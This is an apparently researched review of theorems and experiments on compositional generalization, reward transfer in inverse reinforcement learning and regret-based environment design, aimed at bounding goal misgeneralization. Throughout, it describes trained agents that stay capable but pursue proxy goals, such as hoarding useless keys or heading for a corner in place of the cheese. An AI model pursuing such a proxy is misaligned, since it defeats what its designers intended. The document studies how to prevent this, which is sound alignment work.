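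In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind for networks that handle each task by adding together a few modules, or sets of weights, from a shared pool. In their example, there are six modules, each task uses two, and the learner trains on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. It has seen every module, but it fails on a task that combines modules 1 and 6, because no training task links the first three modules with the last three and it may have learned the two groups in incompatible ways. Adding the pair 3–4 solves the problem. Schug and colleagues use the term "connected support" for the condition that training tasks link all the modules in this way. "Red coin" and "blue wall" alone don't meet it, because they share neither a colour nor an object, but adding "red wall" connects them.

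With connected support, a learner that fits the training tasks perfectly can handle every combination of modules, and the number of training tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The theorem requires the learner's network to be the same size as the one that generated the tasks. In experiments, a somewhat larger network helped, but a much larger one did worse. The learner still fits the new task's module weights to demonstrations of that task, so the theorem doesn't show that a description could replace them.

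In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) replaced the demonstrations with a description of each task, which they gave to ordinary networks as an input. They then tested the networks on combinations held out of training. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained essentially all of the variation in the correct outputs when the description was a sentence, and about 97 per cent when it was a set of examples. Larger networks did better if there was enough training data, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The same pattern appeared in a grid world, where the networks had to learn the best behaviour for combined rewards.

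Consistent with the theory, performance fell when the training tasks split the modules into separate groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that in this case different families of tasks produce the same training data, so no learner of any size is guaranteed to generalize correctly. Performance also dropped noticeably when some modules appeared rarely.

Some networks failed even when given a complete description of the task, in the form of the exact list of modules. Redhardt and colleagues could not recover the list from the deeper layers of these networks. They mostly studied descriptions that fully determine the task, and acknowledge that real ones may be ambiguous or incomplete. They also point out that the underlying modules are usually unknown for real data, which makes it hard to check whether training has covered them.

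Scale alone seems to do little to help models generalize. *COGITAO* (2025), which tests models on visual reasoning puzzles, found no noticeable improvement on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. In controlled experiments on vision models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* attributed success to the variety of combinations in the training data, not the amount of data. These results fit those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks failed when the training data covered the possible combinations poorly.

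What the training data must cover depends on how the parts combine. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) gives the example of pictures made from two shapes. If the shapes always appear in similar positions, the front one hides most of the back one, so no learner can reconstruct the back one, even if the data include every position of each shape.

Image classifiers that take written prompts closely resemble the linear mapping in the red-coin example. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, turns "a photo of a cat" into a list of numbers and uses it as the weights of a linear head. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what properties a picture's representation must have for such heads to work on every combination of concepts. One training set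 they consider contains a starting combination and, for each concept, one more combination that changes only that concept. If the concepts are colour and object and the starting combination is "red wall", the other two could be "red coin" and "blue wall".

They prove a result for concepts with two values each. Suppose heads trained on any set of this form classify every combination correctly and with the same probabilities. Then the representation must be a sum of one part per concept, and the differences that separate concepts must be at right angles to one another. CLIP and two similar groups of models have this structure only partly, and the models that have more of it do better on unseen combinations. The framework describes which concepts are present but not how they relate, so it gives a cat on a person and a person on a cat the same description.

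Such relations matter for instructions too. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of a necessary and sufficient condition for generalizing to new combinations. Part of the condition is that the network's computation follows the same hierarchy of parts as the task. A designer cannot verify this by looking at the training data, because it is a requirement on the trained model.

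*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) shows that a language model that reasons in steps may learn every module correctly and still fail on a new prompt that combines them in a new way. Its guarantee holds only if the model already knows that each local combination of choices in the new task is compatible. In experiments that withheld some skills from training, showing the model the missing skills one at a time did not restore performance on deeper problems, but showing them in combination did. Similarly, an agent that has learned "collect coins" and "avoid red objects" separately may follow both instructions perfectly until it meets a red coin, where the two conflict.

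## When does a goal learned in several environments carry over to new ones?

An agent that understands its instruction still has to carry it out in environments where its actions have different effects. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied a closely related problem. They infer the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour, then use it to train a policy for an environment with different dynamics. If they infer the wrong reward, the new policy may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Some of their theorems bound regret in a new environment without using any rewards or demonstrations from it, which makes them the closest existing results to a bound on goal misgeneralization.

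### Why one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

Suppose a picker has a crate that is either empty or full. The picker can fill an empty crate by dropping apples into it or by placing them in gently. With a full crate, the picker can wait or deliver it to the foreman, who pays 10 and hands back an empty one. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Someone who watches the picker could infer either of these rewards:

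| Crate | Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Drop apples in | 0 | 7.2 |
| Empty | Place apples in | 0 | 7.2 |
| Full | Wait | 0 | −0.8 |
| Full | Deliver | 10 | 2 |

Filling a crate and delivering it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 7.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 9 under the alternative. If the picker waits one step before delivering, both values fall to 8.1. For a picker who starts with an empty crate, each course of action has the same value under both rewards, so an observer cannot tell which reward is the true one by watching the picker in this orchard.

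The alternative is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state an arbitrary number v, called its potential, and adds γ·E[v(next state)] − v(current state) to the reward of each action, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ is 0.9 and v is 8 for a full crate and 0 for an empty one. The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over time the additions cancel except for minus the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

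Suppose the picker moves to an orchard with weaker crates, where dropped apples break through the bottom and leave the crate empty, but placing them in gently still works. The best policy is to place the apples gently and deliver the crates, which earns about 47 in total. Under the alternative reward, dropping apples into a broken crate forever is worth 7.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 72, so a picker with that reward would do this and earn none of the actual reward. This happens because the alternative reward assigns the value of having a full crate, 7.2, to the act of dropping apples.

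An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. The theorems below mostly assume an entropy-regularized expert, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Such an expert takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/τ), where q is the action's long-run value and τ is a temperature. The ratio between two probabilities then shows how much better one action is than another. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result about such an expert. For any choice of potentials v, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal with v as its value function:

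r(s, a) = τ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. One expert in one environment therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, even if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or changing the units does not affect behaviour in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when the environments tried so far have not forced the agent to reveal a preference. In their example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the walls settles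 the question, because the agent then goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

An experimenter who can create any dynamics can find the rewards of d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. One environment can offer this choice for every state, so the number of environments grows slowly with d.

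Real experimenters can usually change only some things, such as the walls of a maze. Amin and Singh tested this case on 10 by 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Each of the many methods they tried that learned from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 about at least one square. When the experimenter can use several mazes, they propose choosing each time the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, and they prove that this is nearly as good as the best possible strategy.

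Rolland and colleagues work out when experts' policies in two environments determine the reward. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains one unknown potential per state. Since the reward is the same in both environments, the two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change either policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. The two orchards with strong and weak crates meet this condition, so an observer who watched the picker in both could reject the alternative reward.

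Sometimes no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. An expert who enjoys sunshine behaves exactly like one who doesn't, so the reward for sunshine stays undetermined in every such environment. This ambiguity usually does no harm. In a grid world with random wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from any number of experts, but the reward they inferred from four experts with different wind patterns produced the best policy for other wind patterns too.

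They also prove that a reward that fits two experts is sure to give an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Ambiguity that was harmless can therefore become harmful when an agent gains control over something it could not influence before. For example, a picker who moves to a greenhouse with adjustable blinds might start to act on a taste for sunshine that had not shown in any orchard.

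Knowing the features of the reward reduces the ambiguity. In a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest but cannot influence its own productivity, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the behavior of two experts was enough to determine all three weights.

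Another solution is to resolve the ambiguity with an assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) use an anchor, which specifies the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. In the crate example, if we know that waiting and dropping apples earn nothing in themselves, only the true reward remains, and one expert is enough. They then estimate the best policy for a target environment from demonstrations in the source environment and transitions, without rewards, in the target. Because they estimate the reward and the target policy jointly, small errors in the source estimate have no first-order effect on the target estimate. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Their error bounds require the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy would use.

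An anchor is a reasonable assumption about an expert whose rewards we partly know. It is less plausible for a trained agent, because we cannot decide by convention which intermediate steps the agent values. For example, the agents of Langosco and colleagues collected useless keys, as if a key had value in itself.

### The reversed reward

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, the observer can only find a reward for which the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly such a reward can transfer. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ is 0.9.

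In environment A, the next state is 0 with 75 per cent probability whatever the expert does. In environment B, that probability is 25 per cent, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Suppose the observer infers the opposite of the true reward, −1 for each step in state 1. The expert in A is optimal for this reward because actions there don't affect the next state. The expert in B is nearly optimal for it. If β is 0.1, its total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus, is about 0.013 below the optimum by direct calculation. Yet A and B satisfy the rank condition for every β above zero.

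In environment C, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1, where it stays forever. The best policy leaves state 0 with a probability of about 79 per cent at each step, and the best policy for the reversed reward leaves with a probability of about 4 per cent. Averaged over the two starting states, the reversed reward costs the agent about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The formula for C printed in the paper has state 1 where this description has state 0. It would give a loss of only about 1.1, while the version here reproduces the published 4.81.)

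A trained agent with the reversed reward would look just as good in A and B, with regret of zero in A and about 0.013 in B. But it would avoid the rewarding state as soon as it could choose.

### The angle between two environments

The example is possible because of reward shaping. In each environment, the shaping terms form a linear subspace of the possible rewards, and adding any of them to a reward leaves behaviour there unchanged. If the subspaces for two environments are nearly parallel, a reward can be far from the true one and still be close, in each environment, to a reward that produces the same behaviour as the true one.

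Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to flat sets of higher dimension. The first principal angle between two environments is zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. For A and B with β = 0.1, θ₂ is only about 3.8°.

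Now picture each expert as confining the inferred reward to a strip around a line. Two strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a small square, but two nearly parallel strips overlap in a long thin diamond, and the inferred reward could be at its far tip. If the strips have half-width w, the inferred reward can be as far as w/sin(θ₂/2) from the true one. Regret depends on the square of this distance, which gives their Theorem 3.10. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions

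regret ≤ ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)).

The constant η measures how strongly the entropy bonus penalizes a change in behaviour, and σ measures how much behaviour must change when the reward changes.

The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 900 for A and B, and its minimum is 2, reached when the environments differ as much as possible. It plays the same role as 1/ν in a representation-transfer bound, and the analogy is exact in one respect. For a reward change of length one that is orthogonal to the constants, the part that affects behaviour can differ between the two training environments. The squared size of that part, averaged over the two environments, has a minimum of sin²(θ₂/2) across all such reward changes. Similarly, ν in the linear case is, up to a constant, the average squared weight on the feature direction that gets the least weight.

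However, ν and θ₂ describe different kinds of variety. Adding tasks with new heads raises ν, while θ₂ depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor. Theorem 3.10 needs no labels from the new environment because it assumes the reward stays the same there.

With only one expert, a guarantee is still possible for environments that resemble the expert's own. According to Theorem 3.11, even if the expert is exactly optimal for the inferred reward, the bound on regret is

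2 · D² · sin²(θ_max) / η,

where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. More demonstrations do not lower this value. Small changes in the dynamics keep the angle small, but some large changes do too. For example, an environment that sends the agent to state 0 with a probability of 75 per cent whatever it does has the same shaping terms as one that does so with a probability of 25 per cent.

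### How large are the constants?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also work out η and σ. For the usual entropy bonus, known as Shannon entropy, the regret bound in Corollary 3.13 is ε̂ multiplied by

2H²·D·|S|·|A|^(2+H)·e^(2RH/τ) / (ν_min²·τ·sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and ν_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. The paper also gives a version for Tsallis entropy, a bonus that makes bad actions less rare.

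The table applies both formulas to the smallest possible case, with two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, τ = 1, an equal chance of starting in either state, and the best possible angle.

| Discount factor γ | Steps ahead H | Multiplier, Shannon | Multiplier, Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 million | 45 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 × 10¹²⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

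The theorem divides total reward by H, and in those units the regret in this example cannot exceed about 2.7. With γ = 0.9 and Shannon entropy, the bound is therefore uninformative unless ε̂ is below about 10⁻¹⁸. Reaching that ε̂ would take something like 10³⁶ demonstrations, because the number the paper's algorithm needs is proportional to 1/ε̂².

The exponential arises because an expert who almost never takes a bad action gives the observer almost no information about how bad it is. Bad actions can become rarer as the temperature falls and the horizon lengthens. If the expert never takes them, the proof method no longer works, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without further restrictions on the reward.

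The bounds describe the worst case, and the paper's experiment gave far better results. It used two experts in a grid world, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger wind increased θ₂. It also brought the inferred reward closer to the true one and improved the resulting policy, both in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings. A larger θ₂ therefore seems to help transfer, as the theorem predicts, even though the theorem's numerical bounds are useless as guarantees.

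### Choosing the training environments

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which environment the expert demonstrates in next. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

Each environment has an information matrix, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would react to a small change in the weights in each direction. If the behaviour would not react in some direction, no number of demonstrations in that environment can determine the weights in that direction. This happens with shaping and with rewards in states the agent cannot reach. The directions that can be determined from at least one available environment form the identifiable subspace, which has dimension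 d_U.

The method begins with a warm-up that uses the environments in turn, until the estimated weights are good enough to compute the information matrices. After that, it always chooses the environment that would add the most information relative to what the observer already has. By Theorem 3.6, once the warm-up has taken no more than half of the rounds, the regret in every available environment is at most of order

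d⋆ · d_U / (number of demonstrations),

leaving out logarithms. Here d⋆ is a measure of dimension that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. If the observer used the environments in turn throughout, the same analysis would replace d_U with the number of environments. With 100 environments and 10 identifiable directions, choosing well improves the guarantee tenfold.

Theorem 3.7 extends the result to environments from outside the available set:

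regret ≤ (a term that shrinks as above) + (a constant) · g⊥ · B².

B is the maximum length of the weights, and g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals. The second term is a bias that more demonstrations cannot reduce. In the coin game, if the coin and the wall are always together in training, the split of reward between them is one of these directions, so the bias remains even after a billion levels of the same kind. Once one environment separates the coin from the wall, that direction contributes instead to the term that shrinks with data, although the warm-up may be long if the separation has little effect on behaviour.

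Villin and colleagues tested several methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. The expert had ten training environments and gave 100 demonstrations. In training sets they call uniformly diverse, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the other kind of training set, some environments resembled each other and some were isolated. The table gives the worst regret in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

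| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
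| RIME, one policy imitating many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The training set mattered more than the method. Training on the uniformly diverse environments one after another gave about a quarter of the regret of the best method on the unevenly diverse set. With only one environment, reward learning did slightly worse than copying the expert's actions. The figures do not separate the bias from the error that more demonstrations would have removed.

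In a second test, the available environments were 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as using the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An entropy-regularized expert moves at random in such a maze, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable.

### From observed experts to trained agents

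These theorems all concern an observer who infers an expert's reward. Applying them to a trained agent requires a small further inference, because the central lemma of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour works in both directions. It relates the distance between two rewards to the regret, under one, of an agent that optimizes the other. We can therefore substitute the agent's carried-over objective for the inferred reward and the intended goal for the expert's reward.

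Suppose the agent's regret under the intended goal is at most ε̂ in each of two training environments. The lemma then limits how far apart the two rewards can be in each environment, ignoring shaping:

distance in each training environment ≤ √(2ε̂/σ)

Dividing by sin(θ₂/2) gives a limit on their distance apart from constants, and the other half of the lemma turns this into regret:

regret in a new environment ≤ (distance)² / (2η) ≤ ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2))

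So under these assumptions, low training regret in sufficiently different environments does bound goal misgeneralization, without labels or corrections in the new environment.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must choose actions in the entropy-regularized way, with a known temperature, and must be equally good at optimizing its reward in the new environment. It must also pursue one fixed reward everywhere, and whether it does is a separate question. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, allow for slightly suboptimal experts by including an extra error term, so the agent's optimization may be slightly imperfect too. The regret in the bound includes the entropy bonus, which a designer may not care about.

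The features that the reward depends on must also be known, or every state must occur in training. A level with the coin in the middle is a different state from any level with the coin at the end, so if the carried-over objective could assign an arbitrary reward to every state, we could learn nothing about its rewards in middle-coin levels by training without them. But if the objective is a weighted sum of a coin feature and a wall feature, a few levels with the coin moved are enough to determine both weights.

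For weighted sums of known features, the information matrices of Villin and colleagues lead back to the ratio κ of the coin-and-wall model. If the agent's weights differ from the intended ones by a small amount δ, its regret in an environment with information matrix M is about ½·δᵀMδ. So

regret in the new environment ≤ κ · (average training regret), approximately,

where κ is now the largest ratio between δᵀMδ in the new environment and its average in training. This approximation avoids the exponential constant, but it holds only for small δ, and training regret alone may not guarantee that δ is small. The reversed reward of the earlier example is as far from the true one as it can be, and its training regret was only 0.013. Most of the difficulty in the exact theorem comes from ruling out distant rewards of this kind.

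Mazes with no reachable coin could also weakly discourage a proxy goal during training, if the agent receives an entropy bonus. Every policy earns the same reward in these mazes, so ordinary training gives an agent no reason to stop heading for the wall. With an entropy bonus, random movement is optimal, and an agent that heads for the wall loses part of the bonus. Villin and colleagues tested only whether such mazes help an observer.

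### Counting mistakes instead of preventing them

Corrections from a person can replace some of the diversity in training environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for one person on a sequence of tasks. The reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as parking the car, and an unknown part that never changes, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the agent's policy earns over ε less reward than the best policy, this counts as a mistake and the person shows the agent the right behaviour.

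The agent keeps a set of candidate values for the unknown part and acts on the centre of the set. Each mistake rules out about half of the set, and the agent encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid. With d unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε),

whatever tasks come up and in whatever order. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,060. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than something of order d·log(1/ε).

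This result does not require diverse tasks. If the tasks are all alike, the agent copies the first correction and makes no further mistakes, although it may learn almost nothing about the person's values. A new kind of task may then lead it to make a mistake years later. The bound limits how many mistakes exceed ε but not how large each one is, and a single mistake may do great harm. The result also requires a person who notices each mistake and can demonstrate the right behaviour, and a zero-shot agent has no such person.

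To recover the unknown part itself, Amin and colleagues again need diversity. If the environment is fixed and the agent may choose only the known part of the reward, the error in its estimate is at most

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread,

where K is the number of policies the agent compares. The spread measures how much the places those policies visit differ in the direction where they differ least. If every policy visits the same places equally often, the spread is zero and the agent can learn nothing. If the agent may also choose the environment, a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε) is enough, however many states there are.

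### Rewards built on learned features

Most of these results assume either that every state can be listed or that the features are known. In a transfer theorem, by contrast, the learner has to find the features itself, as a neural network agent does. Villin and colleagues suggest using a network's last hidden layer as the features, but leave this for future work.

*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this question. It considers many tasks whose rewards put different weights on a few shared objectives, such as energy use, safety and completion for a fleet of robots. The learner estimates the shared representation and each task's weights together, and the paper relates error in the representation to regret. But the learner explores each task's rewards, so the setting is not zero-shot.

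Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to combining a learned representation with reward transfer. They pool demonstrations from many agents that act in the same environment with different rewards, and assume that a few shared factors generate all the rewards. No agent has to visit every state, as long as the other agents' demonstrations make up for the states it misses. Tran and colleagues give guarantees for recovering the rewards and for learning policies in new environments, where their method had lower regret than the alternatives they tested.

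The shaping ambiguity remains even when agents' rewards share factors. If we shape each agent's reward with potentials that are linear in that agent's weights, the new rewards have just as few factors and produce the same behaviour. Demonstrations from one environment therefore need a further assumption, such as an anchor, before the rewards can transfer safely. The theorems based on principal angles rely on varied dynamics instead, but they assume the features are known.

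## Can the choice of training environments guarantee the intended goal?

The reward-transfer theorems need an agent that pursues one fixed reward in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this requirement by bounding the agent's behaviour directly. Their training method keeps choosing the environments in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy, rather than drawing environments at random. In the orchard, a foreman would look for the trees where the picker's mistakes are worst. If the picker goes by colour, those are the trees whose fruit reddens early.

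### Levels that separate two goals

A level is one complete setting of an environment. In a maze, it fixes the walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. Training and deployment have the same possible levels and the same reward function, but the levels occur with different frequencies in each.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If the cheese is in the top left corner, the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese, so training there cannot correct a mouse that cares only about the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C on the intended goal. If walls cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy does equally well at "go to the corner", including one that stays away from the cheese,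 so the level counts as distinguishing even though some corner-seeking mice would find the cheese by accident.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The remaining levels in both are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is near zero and β is near one.

### Why ordinary training permits the proxy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Real training never finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy within ε of it. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove (Theorem 1) that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these near-optimal policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and earns over βC less than the best policy in deployment.

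The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing levels, the policy follows the proxy and loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it acts optimally for the proxy but loses more than C. Its loss in any level is at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, with α = 0.1 per cent, ε = 1 per cent, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.1 per cent of the largest possible return on average in training can lose more than half of it in deployment.

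The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels largely corrected the agents, although ignoring the coin would have reduced their reward very little.

An average-case guarantee is still possible if the distinguishing levels in deployment are of the same kind as those in training. Training regret of at most ε then limits deployment regret to (β/α)·ε, which has the same 1/a factor as the coin-and-wall model. For ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the limit is 0.1 when α is 10 per cent and rises to 1, the whole range of returns, when α is 1 per cent.

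### Why minimax regret rules it out

Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. The minimax expected regret objective is

minimize over policies π: max over level distributions Λ of (expected regret of π under Λ).

If a policy comes within ε of the minimum, its return on the intended goal is within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

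The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can behave optimally in every level and have a worst-case regret of zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret in deployment is therefore also at most ε, however often each level occurs.

The proof does not depend on the proxy, so it holds for every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. It also does not establish what the agent is pursuing, so the agent may follow a proxy wherever doing so reduces its performance by at most ε.

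Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every distribution must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. The objective and the guarantee are therefore nearly equivalent, and the hard part is reaching the objective in training, which requires finding the worst levels. If the adversary, the part of the training system that chooses levels, finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the bound becomes ε + δ. If it finds no regret above 0.05 but misses a type of level where the regret is 0.9, then δ is 0.85 and the guarantee is almost useless.

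The adversary must also maximize regret rather than just minimize the agent's return. A return-minimizing adversary can wall off the cheese, so that every policy gets zero reward and the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a regret-maximizing adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

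### The price of a worst-case guarantee

Theorem 2 assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the level. If something relevant is hidden, there may be no policy that does well in every level, and the bound grows to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable under the deployment distribution.

In the example of the two foremen, g can be large if we treat the foreman's taste as a hidden part of the level. The picker who minimizes worst-case regret tosses a coin for every apple and has a regret of 1. If every foreman in deployment wants firm fruit, a picker who always chose firm apples would have no regret, so g is 1. Even if 5 per cent of foremen want soft fruit, the coin toss has ten times the average regret of always picking firm apples. Someone who fears a single disastrous orchard might accept the higher average regret to limit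 the worst case, but most growers would not.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, identify a related problem in training. Once the agent's regret is within the minimax bound on all levels, the adversary selects only levels where regret cannot fall further, and learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement along these lines could repair the guarantee for agents with a partial view.

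It also matters how much harm a small regret allows. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that regret measures the distance from the optimum, so it does not distinguish a missed opportunity from a disaster. The paper proposes two other reference points. The baseline value is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as replacing a city with random blocks. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the gap between these two values.

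If the best policy does at least as well as having no agent, a regret of at most ε keeps η at or below ε divided by the gap between the no-agent baseline and the orthogonal value. In the paper's gridworld example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a regret of 0.78 could undo at most a tenth of the gap. A small worst-case regret therefore rules out catastrophe in this sense, provided that the gap is large compared with ε. A large regret doesn't establish whether the agent is harmful or safe.

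### How a training system looks for the worst level

Researchers call this kind of training regret-based unsupervised environment design. *PACE* (2026) describes PAIRED as the first principled method. PAIRED trains two agents and a level generator. The generator's reward is the difference between the two agents' returns, which pushes it towards levels that one agent can solve and the other cannot. A later method, prioritized level replay, drops the second agent. It stores levels the learner has already seen and replays those with the highest scores.

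Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods derived from level replay. The first, PLR⊥, samples levels from a fixed training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels, and trains only on levels from the store. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. They compared both with domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn directly from the fixed mixture.

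Both regret-based methods require the return of an optimal policy. The researchers tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, and also tried computing it exactly. The exact computation used a shortest-path calculation for the two cheese worlds. For keys and chests, it involved comparing 21,600 possible collection orders per level.

### Three grid worlds

The corner, dish and keys worlds all used 13 by 13 mazes. In the keys world, non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so hoarding keys there wasted time. The researchers trained agents on mixtures with no distinguishing levels, a small share of them, or only distinguishing levels. They tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

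Domain randomization produced proxy-seeking agents, as Theorem 1 allows, when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10 per cent of levels, or about 1 per cent in the dish world. These agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they were capable but pursued the wrong goal.

The regret-based methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the mixture. In the corner world, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the mixture, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

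In the dish world, 1,500 million steps of randomization did less to prevent the failure than most regret-based methods did within 200 million steps. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step because the system also had to play levels it was only evaluating, but their total training time was still several times shorter.

ACCEL failed in the keys world when it had to estimate regret, doing worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so its best past return is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. An agent that always detours for useless keys has only recorded returns that include the detour, so its estimated regret is small where its real regret is large. PLR⊥, which cannot multiply the wrongly chosen levels by editing them, was less affected.

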